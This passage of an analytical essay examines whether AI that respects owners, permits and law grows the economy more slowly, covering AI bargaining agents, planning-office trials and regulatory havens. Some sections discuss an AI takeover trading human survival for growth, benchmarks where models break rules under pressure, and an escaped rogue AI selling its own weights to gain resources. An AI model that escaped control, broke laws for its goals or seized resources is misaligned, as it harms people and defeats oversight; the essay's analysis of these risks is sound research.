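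Growiec and Prettner also say that AI able to do all human work would speed up growth somewhat even without a takeover. But their calculations use the historical growth rate for the no-takeover case, which exaggerates the benefit of a takeover.

In the model, an AI does not grow the economy faster by ignoring people. An AI that cares about people divides output between human consumption and new machines, while one that cares only about paperclips makes paperclips in place of the goods people consume. Everyone in the paperclip economy dies, but if both AIs reinvest the same share of output, both economies grow at the same rate.

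A takeover could also go wrong in less obvious ways. The AI's idea of what people need might omit something vital, such as fresh water, or include something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. The AI might ignore pollution and other side effects that build up during rapid growth. It might also stop working after people had come to depend on it, and growth would then collapse.

Growiec and Prettner calculate what risk of immediate extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for growth of 30%. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the acceptable risk is 69% if every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. If the benefits of getting richer level off, which they consider more realistic, it is about 7 in a million.

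Even the 69% figure holds only if the alternative is 1.75% growth. If AI that respected human owners could produce 20% growth without a takeover, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 25%.

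## Can AI make permission quick and cheap?

AI that waits for permission grows the economy more slowly, mainly because getting permission takes so long. Paying owners slows growth much less. If AI could also do the searching, drafting, negotiating and checking, much of the slowdown might disappear.

The theory behind this hope comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a firm would gain $500,000 by running gas turbines for a summer, and the noise would cost the neighbours $300,000. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the firm can pay them $400,000 and both sides gain. If the firm has a right to make noise, the neighbours won't offer enough to stop it, so the turbines run either way. If the noise would cost the neighbours $700,000, the turbines stay off either way. When bargaining is free, who holds the legal right affects who pays, but not whether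 the turbines run.

Bargaining usually isn't free, though. If it costs $250 to find and agree terms with each of 1,000 neighbours, the total of $250,000 is more than the $200,000 the two sides would gain from a deal. The turbines then stay off whenever the neighbours hold the right, and the lost $200,000 is a growth penalty caused entirely by the cost of making the deal. If AI cut that cost to $20 a neighbour, the deal would go ahead.

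Who holds the right can still matter a little. Krier points out in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, and that poor people may sell a right cheaply because they need the money.

### What could AI agents do?

For a power line across 300 parcels, an AI agent could search land records for the owners, estimate each parcel's value, model the noise at each house and send everyone a tailored offer on the same day. A human negotiator who spent 20 hours on each owner would need about three years. AI agents could talk to all 300 at once, although the owners would still need time to decide.

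Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. They also expect agents to bargain more patiently because, unlike human negotiators, agents aren't in a hurry. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. A firm that started negotiating this early could do much of its waiting for permission before it had bought any machines.

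Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and advocates for them. A delivery truck's agent would find that a family with an asthmatic child charges a high price for diesel fumes, and would either pay or take another street. A developer's agent would look for a price at which every homeowner in a neighbourhood would agree to a new building. This is a thought experiment that nobody has tried in a real town.

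### Trials in English planning offices

Governments have tried using AI for the paperwork, and England has published some results. A tool called Extract turns old planning maps and documents into digital data. New Start reports that in three councils it cut the work from an hour or two per document to three minutes. Officers still check everything it produces, and about two-thirds of cases needed only minor edits, according to the housing ministry's post *Extract is here* (MHCLG, 2026). *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (MHCLG, 2026) describes a trial in which another tool summarised three public consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand.

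The savings are smaller for an officer's job as a whole. MHCLG's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026) reports that officers in Leeds saved about one day a week when they used an AI assistant on live applications for three months. The national estimates are also uncertain. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) says that Extract could save 250,000 hours a year in total and about 255 hours for the average council. England has a little over 300 planning authorities, so 255 hours each comes to only about 80,000 hours, unless the two figures count different things.

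None of these trials measured how much sooner anyone got a permit. The time saved for applicants could be very different from the time saved for officers, because officers spend very little of the waiting time working on any one application. Digital planning software that was not described as AI cut the time needed to validate and assess a homeowner's application by 40%, which in Lambeth meant 35 minutes (MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025)). The whole job had therefore taken less than an hour and a half, while *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) puts the average wait for a decision at eight weeks. Saving 35 minutes of work shortens that wait only if applications are queuing for an officer's time.

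Google DeepMind (2026) is helping to build a newer prototype and describes its goal as cutting the eight weeks to four. Early trials began in May 2026, and the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout. English law gives neighbours at least 21 days to comment on an application, so even if the prototype works perfectly, about three of the four weeks will be a waiting period that only Parliament or ministers can shorten.

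In Binder's lag table, a three-week wait would lower growth only from 0.70 a year to about 0.69, even if every finished building stood idle during the wait. Cutting a 21-month wait to three months would raise growth from 0.48 to 0.66, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. But the English prototype handles loft conversions and extensions. Large power stations and data centres involve harder questions and more lawsuits, and there is no comparable trial for them.

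### When cheap bargaining still fails

A deal that would benefit both sides can fall through even when negotiating takes no time or money. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know what a property is worth to themselves but not to the other, and the ranges of their possible values overlap, no way of negotiating can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale happens. The theorem assumes that either side can walk away and that nobody else subsidises the deal.

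Suppose a parcel is worth $240,000 to its owner and $260,000 to a firm. Each knows only that the other's figure is between $200,000 and $300,000, with every value equally likely. The owner writes down an asking price and the firm writes down a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, the parcel sells for the average of the two. The owner would get a better price by asking for more than $240,000, and the firm would pay less by bidding under $260,000. If each expects this of the other, the owner does best by asking for about $252,000 and the firm by bidding about $248,000. The bid is then too low, so the sale fails and they miss out on a combined gain of $20,000.

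Under these rules, a sale happens only if the parcel is worth at least $25,000 more to the firm than to the owner. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would do better on average. Faster agents don't solve this, because they have the same reason to hide what their clients would accept. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices.

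In a fast-growing economy, it may not matter much if a firm and a single owner hide what a parcel is worth to them. If no owner values the parcel above $300,000 and the firm would pay up to $5 million, an offer of $300,000 leaves both sides better off without either having to reveal its valuation. The owner might still demand more if she knew how much the firm would pay.

Bargaining is much harder when a project needs many owners to agree, because any one of them can hold out. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept. Software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for everyone. He argues that owners do best by entering their true lowest price, because exaggerating might prevent the deal without raising their own payment.

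This works only if an owner's answer can't change the common price. Suppose a power line worth $100 million would cross the land of 300 owners, and the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly between $200,000 and $400,000. These add up to about $90 million, so a deal could benefit everyone. But a common price that satisfies the most reluctant owner must be close to $400,000 each, or about $120 million in total, so the deal fails. If the club instead paid each owner what they asked for, everyone would have a reason to ask for more. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of a unanimous deal like this falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

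Cheap AI also helps people who want to stop a project. Shahidi and colleagues describe how job applicants flood employers with AI-written applications, which makes it harder to pick the right person. Objectors could do the same to a planning office, and developers could file ten applications for every site they need. AI can summarise the objections, but officials still have to answer any valid new point, and lawsuits take up judges' time. A fee for each objection would reduce the number, but it would also deter poor neighbours with a serious complaint. Allowing one objection per verified resident seems fairer.

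### Prices, taxes and options

When a court sets the price, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem no longer applies, because the owner can't refuse to sell. In the power-line example, a price of $300,000 per parcel costs $90 million, so the line gets built, but half the owners receive less than they would have accepted. A 10% bonus raises the cost to $99 million and reduces the share of underpaid owners to 35%. Michigan's constitution requires a bonus of at least 25% when the state takes someone's main home. A 25% bonus on all 300 parcels would raise the cost to $112.5 million, and the line wouldn't be worth building. AI could value the parcels in an afternoon, which would reduce delay but wouldn't remove the trade-off between paying owners enough and keeping the line worth building.

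Another proposal would make exaggeration expensive. Under a *self-assessed tax*, owners declare what their property is worth and pay tax on that figure. In the standard version, they must also sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Krier suggests such a tax for neighbours who demand absurd sums. Someone who claimed a $10 million loss to block a building would pay tax on $10 million.

The tax has to be very high to work where firms are buying up land quickly. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and the tax is 2% a year of the price she declares. Declaring $400,000 costs her an extra $2,000 a year. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that a firm will buy at that price, exaggerating gains her $20,000 a year on average. To remove her incentive to exaggerate, the tax rate would have to be about as high as the chance of a sale, which is 20%, or $60,000 a year on her house.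 The standard version is also closer to compulsory purchase than to consent, because she must sell to anyone who pays her declared price.

Krier would also make residents who veto a project compensate everyone who loses out as a result, such as people who would have paid lower rents. This would discourage frivolous vetoes, but it would in effect transfer the right from the residents to the developer. Only residents who could afford the compensation could refuse.

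Purchase options interfere much less with owners' rights. A firm pays an owner a few thousand dollars for the right to buy at an agreed price within, say, a year. It collects options on several possible sites and uses the ones that fit together best, so no single owner can demand most of the gain. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously for a similar reason, as Shahidi and colleagues mention. Secrecy may get harder if owners also have AI agents, which could notice someone buying options all along a valley.

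Alternative routes help most when they are local detours around individual parcels. If a line must cross 300 owners' land and each owner has a 1% chance of refusing, a single route has a 5% chance of success. Ten completely separate routes raise that to only about 40%, but being able to avoid any parcel by crossing one neighbouring parcel raises it to 97%. These figures assume that owners decide independently. If a whole county opposes the line, extra options help little.

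### Can an AI give consent for someone?

An AI delegate could raise an approval cap by answering for the people whose consent is needed. Suppose a resident tells her delegate to accept any building more than a mile away that meets certain limits on noise and smoke, to accept a noisier one for $500 a year, and to ask her about everything else. If it asks her about one proposal in 100, she can handle 100 times as many proposals in the same time. That increase is enough for nearly eight years of growth at 0.59 a year.

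This seems like real consent, because she chose the terms and can change them, much as people do when they give a lawyer power of attorney. Consent is more doubtful when the delegate has to guess what she wants. Krier's advocate, for example, would learn from conversations and experience that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. Even a good prediction that she would agree is different from her agreement, and she may not find out that the prediction was wrong until the building is up.

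Shahidi and colleagues expect AI delegates to make more mistakes when people care about many things at once. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about schools, safety, light and dozens of other things. Deciding whether to live next to a server hall is more like buying a house. A delegate that is right 99% of the time would still make about five mistakes in 500 decisions. That's acceptable if a mistake leads to a noisy weekend, but not if it commits a user to selling their home. Delegates should therefore ask before agreeing to anything their users can't undo, which limits how much they can speed up construction.

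The delegate must also act in the interests of the person it represents. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a platform may steer people towards choices that benefit the platform. A few AI companies might supply most people's delegates and also want to build most of the data centres. A resident would have good reason to distrust a delegate made by the company that wants to build next door.

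Under present law, American voters also can't appoint a proxy to vote for them in a public election, so delegates couldn't have voted in the data-centre referendums of November 2026.

### AI that obeys the law

An agent that negotiates quickly might also break the law quickly. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders, and to avoid illegal means when carrying out lawful ones. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps the person they work for. They care most about basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and don't insist that agents obey every rule perfectly. They think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials.

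Unclear law is harder to deal with, because an agent that trusted its own interpretation might act on an eccentric one. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent instead predict how a court would rule, assuming that no judge is bribed and no evidence is hidden. Such predictions give little guidance on questions that never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

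How much legal risk an AI agent is allowed to take could decide whether a project waits for a permit. In July 2025, when Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its turbines didn't need permits, a careful agent might have put the chance that a court would agree at 50%. If the agent had to be 95% sure before acting, it would have waited for the permit, but with a lower threshold it might have switched the turbines on.

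Obeying the law does little to hurt an agent's performance when the lawful option is just as good. Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, asked 11 models to choose pictures for websites, T-shirts and slide decks. Half of the available pictures were free to use and half were under copyright. Given a plain request, the proprietary models chose a copyrighted picture about 40% of the time. When told to respect copyright, they chose one 10–18% of the time, and still succeeded at the task more than 98% of the time. People given the same instruction chose one 0–7% of the time. But the researchers had matched every copyrighted picture with a free one of similar quality, so obeying the instruction had almost no chance of hurting performance.

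*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a simulated purchasing agent when the lawful option was slower and more expensive. The agent had to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, compared with $2,800 and two days without the certificate. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across twelve models. When the prompt stated only the requirement, most models always obeyed it. Mentioning a small fine and a low chance of getting caught cut one model's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because it treated the fine as a price. The $2,400 difference is the cost of the rule itself, and a law-abiding human buyer would also have to pay it.

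Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, come closer to measuring how much obedience reduces performance. They tested an older model, GPT-4o, under pressure from simulated bosses and deadlines. When it worked as a team of agents, it completed 96.8% of tasks and scored 38.5% for compliance. As a single agent that reasoned before each step, it completed 88.5% and scored 72.1%. The more compliant single agent therefore completed about 9% fewer tasks, though part of that gap probably comes from how the work was organised. If every machine in an automated economy got 9% less done, growth would fall from 0.59 to about 0.54 or slightly lower. The real loss should be much smaller, because few steps in casting steel or assembling motors raise a legal question.

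Reliability looks like a bigger problem than performance. In *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), the best of seven models complied with European Union law in only about 55% of runs, even though the requests were ordinary. Newer models may do better, but if an agent is often wrong about the law, a human has to check its work, which brings back the delay.

In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) repeat the original article's warning that consulting human lawyers on every legal question would make agents far less efficient. They also report that AI's legal skills have improved quickly. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 got a B at best in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades in 2025. Agents may therefore need lawyers only for hard cases.

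AI could also lose time by obeying rules that people routinely ignore. If traffic moves at 75 miles an hour where the limit is 70, a robot truck that never speeds takes 7% longer than everyone else. The workshop participants discussed a similar problem with European data-protection law, where automatic enforcement could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. AI that followed every rule might therefore be slower than a respectable human firm is today, unless governments first repealed the rules they never meant to enforce strictly.

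## Would a penalty push firms and states to drop the constraints?

If respecting other people's rights slows growth, a firm or state that stops respecting them could outgrow its rivals, which might then feel they had to do the same. How fast it outgrows them depends on the size of the growth penalty and on how much of the economy it starts with.

In Binder's lag table, leaving every finished building empty for an extra 21 months lowers growth from 0.70 to 0.48 a year. If two economies start out equal and only one of them has this wait, the faster one is twice as big after about three years. But if the faster one starts with only 1% of world output while everyone else waits for permits, it needs about 21 years to match the other 99%. The formula is

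years to catch up = ln(*R*) / (*g*₁ − *g*₂)

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the growth rates of the faster and slower economies, and *R* is how many times larger the slower one is at the start. If the faster economy starts with a 1% share, *R* is 99 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. Dividing that by the growth difference of 0.22 gives 21 years for the faster economy to catch up. Starting with a tenth as much adds only about ten years, but halving the difference in growth doubles the time.

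The table shows how many years an economy would need to match the rest of the world if it avoided a cost that everyone else bore. The last column assumes that owners elsewhere receive 5% of output and consume all of it.

| Starting share of output | Others wait 21 months | Others wait 3 months | Others pay owners 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 27 | 37 |
| 10% | 10 | 55 | 73 |
| 1% | 21 | 115 | 153 |
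| 0.01% | 42 | 230 | 307 |

A small economy that refused to pay owners would therefore need generations to overtake a world that paid them. Long waits for government decisions create much more competitive pressure than paying owners does, and governments could relieve most of it by deciding faster, without taking away anyone's right to object.

Growth on Earth may reach its limit before the 21 years are up. At 0.48 a year, the world would be using all the energy it could get by covering the planet with solar panels after only about 14 years. By then, the economy that started with 1% of world output would have about a fifth.

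### Places that say yes

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies how AI could transform the economy, expects some governments to create *regulatory havens*, places that attract activity by allowing what others forbid or delay. His example in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering businesses favourable conditions. He thinks that if the United States blocked construction that could raise incomes to $1 million or more per person, the Emirates would allow it and multiply their income a hundredfold. He expects stricter countries to loosen their rules once they see the results.

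Shulman rejects the common counterexample of nuclear power, which regulation made too expensive in most countries even though it is much safer than fossil fuels. France got cheap, clean electricity from its reactors but could not supply the whole world, so most of the potential benefit was lost when other countries held back. Lacking civilian reactors also did not cause any country to lose the Cold War. An automated economy, by contrast, could start in one country and spread to its trading partners, the oceans and eventually space. Its military value would be closer to that of nuclear weapons, which the great powers either built or relied on an ally to provide.

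Binder similarly predicts that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will go to the state next door, and that if the United States gives them up, China may not. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop everyone else from importing or developing the technology.

This is a strong argument that bans on automation won't last, but it is much weaker for rules that only slow automation. If the rest of the world banned robots and grew at 3% a year, an economy that started with 1% of world output and grew at a rate of 0.59 a year would catch up in about eight years. It would need more than a century if the rest of the world used robots but waited three months for each permit.

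But a haven's size can be a poor guide to how fast it would grow. The Emirates produce about half of 1% of world output. If they could reinvest only their own income, they would need about 24 years to match a world that waited 21 months for permits. If foreign investors moved a tenth of the world's capital there, the Emirates would need about ten years. Much of that money could come from savers in the countries with the strictest rules, even though it would help the Emirates compete with those countries.

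### Have governments raced to weaken their rules?

Governments compete over taxes. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), by Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano, found that among 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999, a country tended to cut its corporate tax rate by about 0.7 percentage points when the others cut theirs by an average of one point.

The evidence on rules that protect people is more mixed. Firms do respond to them. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter Clean Air Act rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries over 15 years, compared with counties under looser rules. Some of that production probably moved to the looser counties. But the strict counties couldn't get it back by weakening the rules, because federal law set them.

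David Konisky (2007) studied how strictly American states enforced pollution laws when they had a choice. In a race to the bottom, states would copy their laxer neighbours and ignore the stricter ones. Konisky found that states followed stricter neighbours as well as laxer ones.

Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found something closer to a race in labour standards. Across 135 countries, weaker standards elsewhere led to weaker standards at home, and the effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. A government that wants AI investment could likewise keep its laws but stop checking whether firms obey them. Neither Tennessee nor Mississippi had to repeal a law for its regulators to let xAI run gas turbines without air permits.

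Competition can also make rules stricter. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cars that met its tough emission limits, and other states later adopted the same limits. The political scientist David Vogel calls this the *California effect*. It works best for rules about the product itself. A robot from a factory on stolen land looks the same as any other, so a country that objected would have to check how the factory got its land.

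American towns and states have mostly been tightening their rules on data centres in 2026, even though a developer they turn away can often build in the next county. But the gains these places gave up were tiny compared with the hundredfold rise in income that Shulman imagines, so their choices are weak evidence about what people would do if a neighbouring state were doubling its output every year.

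### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian countries could expand industry faster because they can make people save more, or because they are more willing to ignore environmental rules. They worry that power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. In the January 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the related possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to develop AGI but still win the race to industrialise with it.

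The saving rate could affect growth almost as much as the 21-month wait for permits. With Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.59, a state that reinvested 80% of its output would grow at about 0.47 a year, and one that reinvested 50% would grow at about 0.30. But a government can raise the saving rate without taking anyone's property or ignoring anyone's objections. A democracy could tax consumption and invest the money, if voters accepted it.

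History gives some support to both sides. Autocracies dominate lists of the fastest-growing countries over a decade, according to The Loop's *Playing the long game*. They can build a dam that displaces millions of people, or ban popular consumer goods to force up saving. They also tend to be poorer, which leaves them more room to grow quickly. *Regimes and industrialization*, which uses data from most countries over 200 years, concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better. But a study coauthored by Daron Acemoglu found that countries that became democracies had 20% higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had if they had stayed authoritarian (Dizikes 2019).

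These findings can all be true if autocracies have more economic miracles than democracies but also more disasters. The average autocracy then grows more slowly, but states racing against autocracies have to worry about the fastest one. Democracy's advantage might also shrink in an automated economy. Acemoglu attributes part of that advantage to broad investment in health and education, which matters less for growth when machines do the work.

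### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The calculations so far assume that growth rates stay constant. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating. Once output can buy more labour, as AI and robots, a larger economy can also improve its technology faster. In *The Industrial Explosion*, he and Hadshar guess that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

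Davidson illustrates the idea with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the speed. If *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, they initially grow at 60% and 40% a year. After a year their outputs are 150 and 67. After 18 months they are 600 and 100, so the larger country has 86% of the total. The equation gives it infinite output two months later, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then.

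On this path, even a short delay for a permit could leave a country far behind. When growth is constant, a country that starts three months late stays the same fraction behind. But if two countries both start with 50 on Davidson's curve, one three months after the other, the late starter is about 12% behind when it begins and 75% behind 20 months later. A government that expected growth to accelerate like this would have a much stronger reason to drop its constraints.

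Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they could grow faster than it could alone. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, and notes that it and its allies together already have more than half.

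No country makes everything it needs, either. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, recovery would take nearly two years. He thinks a country might accept the loss if it expected to dominate the world economy afterwards, especially if it could separate from its trading partners gradually.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries can copy the leader. They can hire its AI, take apart its robots and train their own models on what its models produce. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to factories in, say, Germany, which would then make many of the new robots. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest,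 but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double that every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. With an advantage of only 0.22 a year from ignoring permits, it would need about 27 years. So the company would need far better technology than its rivals, and breaking the law would contribute very little.

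A country could also become dominant by outgrowing the rest of the world, which Davidson presents as a route that needs no aggression and violates no international norms. A country with most of the world's AI might do this while paying every landowner and waiting for every permit.

The rules could matter more in places that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's energy could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention solar farms on the high seas as another possible land grab. In November 2026, a Forethought podcast discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket flies. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space but barely addresses who may use the energy there. An AI that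 waited for countries to agree on how to share that energy might arrive after another AI had taken the best positions, and the resulting loss might never shrink, unlike the loss from a late permit on Earth.

### How long would a lead last?

The 21-month permit wait produces a growth difference of 0.22 a year, almost enough to meet the research organisation RAND's definition of extreme dominance. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated a leading bloc and a follower under thousands of different assumptions, and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start equal, that takes a growth difference of about 0.23 a year. A difference of 0.22 would make one economy about 80 times as large as the other over the same period.

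In Sytsma's model, the leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. Copying then narrows its lead, while its profits pay for more hardware and its experience of using AI improves the technology. The two sides eventually converged in about a fifth of runs. The leader reached the hundredfold gap in 39–62% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how easily capital could adjust.

These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and aren't forecasts. In 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, a lead in AI technology helped the leader extend it, as it might if AI improved its own successors. Sytsma drew the strength of this feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs had it by assumption. Only about 5% of the runs without this feedback reached a hundredfold gap. The results therefore support Davidson's view that much depends on whether others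 can copy the leader's technology faster than the leader improves it.

A lead that comes from looser permits should be easier to erase than a lead in technology, because the slower country can change its own rules without having to discover or steal anything. An 80-fold gap would open up only if that country kept the 21-month wait for two decades while its rival grew faster. That seems unlikely, but it also means a small gap might be enough to make the country end the wait.

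### What could hold a rule-breaker back?

For many years, a haven with 1% of world output would have to keep the other 99% from shutting it down. It would also need machines from the rest of the world, at least at first. No haven could quickly copy ASML's machines for chip factories, and the United States and its partners already restrict exports of advanced chips. Other countries could also restrict the haven's access to AI. Binder notes that in 2026 the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

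Sytsma tested how well this kind of pressure works, although in his model a follower is trying to restrain a leader. A medium-strength package of controls on chips and supply chains, imposed once the leader's income was five times the follower's, prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6% of the runs with self-improving AI and in about two-thirds of the other runs. Acting earlier worked better. The two-thirds figure is probably the better guide for a haven that is growing faster only because it has dropped some rules.

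Countries can also make obeying the rules a condition of trade. Shipowners register nearly half of the world's shipping tonnage in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have a reputation for light regulation. But these ships still have to enter other countries' ports, where inspectors can detain any unsafe ship, whatever its flag. This pressure works only while a country with looser rules needs to sell abroad. A fully automated economy could use its own output to build more machines, so it might eventually stop needing foreign customers.

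Investors' need for secure property is a weaker restraint. A haven has to protect the property of the people whose money it wants, as Dubai did when it created a financial district with its own English-language commercial courts in 2004. But a haven can respect foreign shareholders' rights while taking land from local farmers. Very high returns would also make investors less worried about a small risk of seizure.

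A government has much more power over a firm within its borders than over another state, but fines may not be enough to deter the firm. In xAI's case, a little over three days of revenue could cover the maximum penalty for a year-long violation. If the economy is doubling every year, a fine that arrives three years later has to be eight times as large to have the same effect. Courts could deter firms better by quickly ordering unlawful plants to close, because firms would then lose the time they had tried to save.

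### Could a rogue AI start small and win?

Xu estimates in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that a company would have between 100 and a million times the resources of an AI that it built and that then escaped. He compares the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if dishonest methods let the employee's money double relative to the fund's every year, it would take 13 years to catch up. If it gained on the fund's by 22% a year, compounded continuously, it would take 42 years.

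But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which could be worth far more than the $100 million. Similarly, a rogue AI has its own *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training. In Xu's example, an AI that cost $1 trillion to train could sell its weights to a competitor for between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. If the sale left it with a tenth of its former owner's resources, it would need only about ten years to catch up. Xu, whose post draws on interviews with Shulman, expects laws against pirated software to reduce the price, but a competitor in another jurisdiction might pay more. A regulatory haven could therefore make a rogue AI more dangerous, even if the haven's government did not intend this.

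In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to doubt that people would have to break the law to keep up with an AI that did. Suppose an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with AI they can trust control the rest. Whatever the rogue AI does to gain influence, people can do the same with each 1% they control, so they should end up with about 99% of the influence. The name comes from a proof about symmetric games, in which a player can adopt any winning strategy that an opponent might have.

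Christiano expects exceptions. People may not have AI that is both trustworthy and as capable as a rogue AI. They have to stay alive, so they can't copy a strategy that makes the planet uninhabitable. They may be easier to manipulate or threaten, and AIs with different goals might still cooperate against them. People also want to spend some of their resources on living well rather than gaining power.

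Obeying the law adds another exception, because constrained AI can't copy a strategy of building without permits. But people who control 99% of the economy can change the law. For example, they could approve industrial zones in advance and then build almost as fast as the rogue AI. They still couldn't lawfully steal from their neighbours or poison them, as the rogue AI could. The gain from not paying owners seems small. Polluting freely could be worth more, since switching to clean energy might slow growth as much as a long permit delay.

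### Choosing to grow more slowly

Some people might want slower growth even if nobody had a right to block faster growth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a strong supporter of progress could still prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month. With monthly doubling, output would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, and voters would have no chance to react. He compares it to a world in which a British prime minister elected in 1800 was still in office because the next election hadn't been held yet.

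*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how a society should adopt a dangerous technology, and its results support this preference under some conditions. In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the long-run cost if it can't.

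In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the affected sectors can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times what it produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

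A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. The delay applies mainly to the most dangerous sectors. By the model's formula, the least dangerous sectors should adopt the slower-growing technology after about 18 years and the faster-growing one after only nine.

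The result depends on the harm being large. If the losses from a disaster in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. The model also assumes that people discount the future at a higher rate than the technology grows, so it can't be applied directly to an economy growing at 59% a year. But it shows that slower growth can be worth accepting for reasons other than fairness to owners and neighbours. A permit requirement that delays a chemical works also gives people time to learn whether the design is safe.

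The model has a single society with no rivals. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. By the same logic, a country that would gain all the extra output from a risky technology but suffer only a fifth of the damage from a global disaster would move too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxing risky uses or banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a better safety record. A country can adopt either policy alone but can't impose it on its rivals.

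Shulman sees this as the main obstacle to slowing down. People who fear very fast growth at home would fear it even more in a hostile country. If everyone else held growth to one doubling a year, a country with 1% of world output that doubled every month would match their combined output in about seven months. If its growth rate were only 0.22 a year higher than theirs, it would need 21 years. An agreement to avoid the fastest growth would therefore need much quicker enforcement than one to respect permits.

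Countries have sometimes made such agreements work. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it barred members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But no country expected the chemicals to give it military dominance, and industry found affordable substitutes for most of them.

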